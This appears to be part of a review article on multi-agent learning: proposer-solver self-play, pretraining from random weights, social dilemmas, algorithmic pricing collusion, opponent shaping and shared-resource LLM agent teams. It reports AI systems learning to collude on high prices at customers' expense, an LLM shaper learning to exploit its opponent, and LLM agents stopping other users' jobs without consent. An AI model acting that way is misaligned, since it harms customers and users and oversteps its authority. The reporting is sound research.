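Almost all of the overall gain came from separating the proposer and solver roles. Adding three more proposers and three more solvers helped greatly on LiveCodeBench but not on the other tests as a whole. A population with eight of each scored about 42.5 overall, little better than the single model, although the researchers tested it after only 100 steps. The results are clearer evidence for training with another agent than for training with many.

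PopuLoRA's results also don't show that two agents beat the best single-model training. For Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights of the same starting model, not just a small adapter, and reported an average of 39.1 on the six mathematics tests that both papers used. PopuLoRA's population averaged about 32. The untrained model scored about 24 in both papers, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the gap. The single model in PopuLoRA's comparison was therefore a fairly weak version of Absolute Zero, and separating the roles may help less when all the weights are trained.

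### Outside information from documents and other models

Python can check a program but not the answers to most factual questions, so *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved documents for checking instead. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, searches for information about it, and writes a question that should lead to that answer.

Before the question enters training, the solver has to answer it using the documents the proposer found, with some irrelevant ones mixed in. If it can't, the method discards the question. Otherwise the solver tries several more times with a search engine instead of those documents, and the proposer's reward is the share of these attempts that fail. The first test stops the proposer from earning rewards with questions that have the wrong answer, and the second rewards it for questions whose answers are hard to find.

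Lu and colleagues report improvements on a range of search benchmarks. Unlike a copy of the model or Python, documents can give the model facts it may not have learned. But they provide a weaker check than Python does, because the check shows that the documents lead to the intended answer but doesn't rule out other answers. Whether two answers match is also judged by a language model, which can make mistakes.

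*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) instead gets variety from interaction between models. It trains several copies of one model on answers from their exchanges with one another, so that they develop different ways of reasoning. This can preserve variety that a single model would lose, but it adds no facts from outside the group. If the copies share an error, their agreement doesn't correct it. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar limitation.

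### Learning from random weights

All these methods begin with a pretrained language model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from skills the model already had. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by starting both the proposer and the solver from random weights.

The proposer writes programs in a very simple programming language. The language can in principle express any computation, and its rules ensure that every program runs. Each program produces a sequence of bytes, the basic units of computer data, and the solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it. Text, images and sound can all be stored as bytes, so the researchers could test the solver on them without training it on any of them.

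Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict. But a proposer can make any sequence harder by adding random bytes, which teach the solver nothing. They instead used the reward

$$r_i=\left|\left\langle\nabla_\theta L(y_i;\theta_e),\;P_e\odot\left(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e\right)\right\rangle\right|.$$

The first part is the gradient, or how the solver's prediction error on sequence $y_i$ changes with its weights, $\theta$. The second compares the solver's weights in the current round, $e$, with its weights at the halfway point of training so far. $P_e$ rescales each weight in the same way as the training algorithm does. The reward is high if training on the new sequence would continue changes that have been under way in the solver's weights for some time.

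For example, suppose a solver has two weights, no rescaling is applied, and its earlier weights minus its current ones are (2, 0). A sequence with a gradient of (0.5, 0.1) earns 1. A random sequence with a gradient of (0, 0.8) earns nothing, even though it would change the solver more. A sequence that the solver has mastered earns almost nothing because its gradient is close to zero.

The solver improved at predicting text, images, speech, music and computer code as it trained for longer. The error followed roughly

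$$L(C)=E+AC^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $E$ is the error that would remain however long training continued. For text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation would remove about a quarter of the error above $E$. Models trained on real text improve at similar rates, but they can reach a lower final error because they also learn facts and vocabulary.

The adaptive proposer worked much better than choosing programs at random from the same language. During self-play, it wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The solver also learned to reverse strings and add numbers from examples in its input, which a solver trained on random programs could not do.

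Sequences from a fixed source, a set of hand-designed grammars, prepared a model better than self-play did for text and code, but self-play prepared it better for images, music and speech. The grammars contain the kind of nested structure found in language, so their advantage resembles the one that the Overcooked policies gained from training in the kitchen where they would be used.

The problems also helped solvers other than the one that had shaped them. Cowsik and colleagues saved the proposer at different stages and used its programs to train new solvers from scratch. Solvers trained on sets that included programs from later stages were better at predicting text, images and sound. This matters because a proposer and solver could have developed a curriculum that helped only that solver, much like the conventions of cooperating agents.

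Self-play also made later training on real data faster. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. These figures exclude the self-play itself, and the gap between the two models' errors had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than those in the other experiments here. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by testing on text and DNA, so natural data had some influence, though a limited one. Some of the improvement may come from simple patterns. The DNA data use only eight of the 256 possible byte values, and a model that learned only this would reduce its error from 8 bits per byte to 3.

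Even so, the solver started with random weights, so it had no hidden skill at predicting text or music for training to bring out. It acquired these abilities from programs that another initially untrained network had learned to write. Cowsik and colleagues do not expect self-play to replace natural data, because it can teach general patterns such as copying and counting but not facts about the world.

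## Prices and shared resources: how learning agents change one another

A proposer that writes harder problems changes what its solver has to learn, which usually helps the solver. Agents with partly conflicting interests also change one another as they learn, but the result can be bad for all of them or for people outside the game. So an agent whose reward is rising may have become more skilled, may be taking more from the others, or may have reached an arrangement that works only with the agents it trained with. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to measure the other agents' rewards and pair the agent with partners from another training run.

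### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the other player chooses action $b$ with probability $\pi_2(b)$. The learner's average reward for action $a$ is then

$$\bar r_1(a)=\sum_b \pi_2(b)\,r_1(a,b).$$

This average shifts whenever the other player changes $\pi_2$, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

The prisoner's dilemma shows where this can lead. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these rewards for the learner:

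| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Learner defects | 0 | −2 |

If the learner cooperates with probability $p$ and the other player with probability $q$, the learner's average payoff per round is $2q-p-2$. Cooperating always lowers the learner's payoff by 1, while the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. A learner that treats the other player as part of the environment will therefore cooperate less.

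Suppose two such learners start at 50% and each lowers its chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points per update.

| Update | Chance of cooperating | Reward if only one had changed | Actual reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | −1.5 |
| 1 | 40% | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 30% | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |

Every update is an improvement against the other player's previous policy, yet both players end up worse off than when they started.

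Repeating the game offers a way out, because players can react to each other's last move. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability $c$ after the learner cooperates and $d$ after it defects. Cooperating still costs the learner 1 now, but it adds $2(c-d)$ to the next round's reward. With Foerster and colleagues' discount factor of 0.96, cooperation pays if

$$2\times0.96\,(c-d)>1,$$

which means a gap of more than 52 percentage points. The gap is 100 points for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A randomly initialised policy usually reacts much less than that, so defecting pays, and both learners tend to settle on it before either has learned to reciprocate. In 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues' ordinary learners averaged −1.98, almost the same as constant mutual defection.

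### Scarce apples and bigger networks

In most real conflicts, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect, as well as which to do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this with a game called Gathering in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents collect apples, which earn 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

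After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, removing the rival brings no benefit.

Agents with larger neural networks, and so more capacity to learn, were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival, whereas collecting apples peacefully requires almost no attention to the other agent. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Here larger networks led to more cooperation, because hunting together was the harder skill.

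Greater capacity therefore made the more difficult behaviour easier to learn, but did not make agents kinder or more hostile in general. In Gathering, aiming well takes skill, but its reward comes from apples that the other agent would otherwise have collected.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, firing the beam brings no immediate reward, so only an agent that values later apples has much reason to do it.

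### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

Two competing shops face a similar dilemma. Both profit from high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would learn to keep prices high without being instructed to or being able to communicate.

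In their basic market, each product costs 1 to make. At the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its price for one period, both charge about 1.47. They would maximise their joint profit by both charging about 1.92. Under the market's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.22 per period at the first price and 0.34 at the second. But a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while its rival kept charging 1.92 would earn 0.41 and leave the rival with 0.20.

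Each algorithm chooses from 15 prices and remembers both firms' prices from the previous period. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, $Q(s,p)$, of the total future profit from charging price $p$ after last period's prices $s$. After each period it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\text{profit}+\gamma\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the new pair of prices and $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces old. With $\alpha$ at 0.15 and $\gamma$ at 0.95, an estimate of 6.0 rises to about 6.03 if the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate for the next period is 6.2. The algorithms begin by choosing prices at random and gradually rely more on the table.

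Q-learning can provably find the best policy for a single learner in an unchanging environment, but there is no such general guarantee when a rival is learning too. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and checked what happened. Nearly all the sessions settled down. They measured the result with

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the profit under full collusion. Depending on the learning settings, the average was between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32.

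High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the algorithms might not have learned that undercutting pays. The researchers tested this by forcing one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other cut its own price in response by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

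After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not do this. When the algorithms had no memory, and so couldn't punish, their profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

Adding competitors reduced the profit gain to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. If researchers looked only at the agents' rewards, this would resemble successful cooperation in Overcooked, but the agents earn these profits by charging customers higher prices.

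### Does collusion survive a new rival?

Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be years in many markets. Firms would probably train their algorithms in simulation first, so an algorithm would compete with its real rival only after it had learned a strategy.

Calvano and colleagues simulated this by pairing algorithms from different sessions. They turned off random exploration but let learning continue. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

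Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained algorithms in nearly the same market, with different production costs, and measured profits in the same way. Pairs that had trained together reached average gains of 70–87%. The researchers then stopped the algorithms from learning and paired them with rivals from runs that differed only in the random seed. Collusion broke down, and the new pairs earned competitive profits on average. Letting them play for longer did not restore collusion. When the new rival also had different production costs, the collusion measure fell by 72% on average.

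The explanation is much the same as for the conventions in Overcooked. Two pairs of agents can settle on the same high price but respond differently when an agent departs from it. Agents from different pairs may then react to each other's unexpected prices in ways that never lead back to the high price.

Collusion in these experiments broke down when the rival changed, but when Eschenbaum and colleagues allowed learning to continue, a fairly high level of collusion eventually returned, as it had in the earlier study. They doubt that this would be practical, because it again took a very long time.

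Restricting what the algorithms could observe made high prices more durable. When each algorithm could observe only its own previous price, the outcome with a new rival was almost the same as in training, although profits were high only in some markets, mainly those with higher costs. This may not be collusion in the sense Calvano and colleagues use, because an algorithm that can't observe a rival's price cut can't punish it directly, but customers would still pay more. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, because similar restrictions at competing firms could keep prices high even if the algorithms never interacted in training.

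### Learning with the other agent's next step in mind

An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the other agent would stay the same. A learner that uses opponent shaping instead accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), by Foerster and colleagues.

Let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be agent 1's expected reward when the two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. LOLA assumes that agent 2 will take an ordinary learning step, $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, and tries to increase $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. With a step size of $\alpha$, agent 1's update is

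$$\Delta\theta^1=\alpha\left[\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\right].$$

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

A simplified version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose agent 2 cooperates half the time whatever happens, and agent 1 cooperates half the time after either move. The discount factor is 0.96 again, and $\eta$ is 0.2.

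| Agent 1's chance of cooperating | Ordinary term | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After agent 2 cooperates | −0.48 | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| After agent 2 defects | −0.48 | −0.77 | −1.25 |

Ordinary learning lowers both chances, which leads to constant defection. The extra term raises the first and lowers the second, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat. Once the gap between the two chances is large enough, agent 2 earns more by cooperating and begins learning to do so.

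If the agents could not remember the last move, the extra term would be zero in this game. Agent 2's incentive to defect would be the same whatever agent 1 did, so agent 1 could not influence how agent 2 learns.

In the full repeated game, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. They also tried mixed pairs, including a second-order version that expects the other agent to use LOLA:

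| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

LOLA earned more than the ordinary learner it played, but that learner also did better than it would have against another ordinary learner. When an agent tried to out-predict LOLA, both did slightly worse, so there was no sign in this experiment of an arms race in prediction. LOLA also had the highest average reward in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against several older learning methods, but was only average at matching pennies.

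LOLA worked less well when agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour. In a game where agents collect red and blue coins, an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point, and the other loses 2. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them. Ordinary learners collected coins regardless of colour.

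LOLA's prediction is also wrong when two LOLA agents interact, because neither takes the ordinary learning step that the other predicts. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that this can stop the agents from converging. To make learning more stable, it restored a part of the calculation that LOLA had left out.

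### Shaping language models

Later methods don't need the other agent's parameters or a formula for its next update. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this approach to two copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. One was an ordinary learner and the other a shaper:

1. The two models play 20 rounds of a simple game.
2. The ordinary learner updates its weights to increase its own reward.
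3. They repeat this until they have played five sets of 20 rounds.
4. The shaper updates its weights to increase its total reward over all five sets.

The shaper's prompt includes the last moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred. Because the shaper is rewarded for the whole series, it can learn to accept an early loss if that leads the other model to play in a way that earns the shaper more reward later.

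| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to defect almost all the time while keeping its opponent cooperating. The opponent would have earned about 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned a best response. In matching pennies, the opponent lost almost every round, which an equilibrium policy would have prevented.

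In the stag hunt, by contrast, the shaper helped both players. Both earn most if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts a hare is safe if the other doesn't cooperate. In 90% of runs, two ordinary learners settled for hares. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stags and tripled their rewards. A shaper can therefore use the same ability to exploit another agent or help it, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper did best under mutual cooperation, its opponent's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

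The researchers tested each shaper with the opponent it had trained with, and they trained a new shaper for each opponent with different starting habits. The results show that one language model can steer another's learning, but not that a trained shaper could steer a learner it hadn't trained with.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a policy that could cooperate without being exploited. Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning made language models from different families greedier. An adapted version of Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, taught the models to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. The resulting agents resisted exploitation even by agents trained specifically to exploit them, which is a harder test than playing with familiar partners.

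In another approach, agents adapt during the game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) first trains a sequence model on 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games between random players. An agent then uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value of each move. The agent can respond to what the other player has done so far without updating its weights.

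### Separate agents for separate users

Agents that have finished training can also conflict over shared resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

The researchers built these agents on existing models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and did not update their weights. The agents could respond to messages and events during a task, but they did not learn from one task to the next.

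The table gives the results for teams whose agents could send messages. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that each group achieved. The third row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
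| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of this looks more like poor coordination than deliberate defection. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. In group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent had often acted before reading it. GPT and Qwen agents did often stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, although groups where this happened usually scored higher.

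The coordinator also had better information because it received every user's request directly. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's team trailed its coordinator by 4 percentage points when each patient gave all the facts in one call, and by 36 points when the facts arrived over several calls. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting interests.

Better instructions closed some of the gaps without training. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call. Opus 5's team then succeeded 95% of the time, more than its coordinator had without those instructions. For group orders, the most useful change was blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages.

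Another problem is that identical agents tend to make the same choice when they receive the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents received a shared record, and each agent's prompt also included a number. Groups of Gemini agents completed an average of 5.50 out of eight jobs when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The overall share of requests for the main option hardly changed, but the requests were spread more evenly across the groups.

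Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. The choice of reward would matter a great deal, because ordinary training for individual reward made language models greedier in the 2025 experiments. An agent trained only to satisfy its own user might learn to read its messages before checking out, but might also learn to stop other people's jobs.
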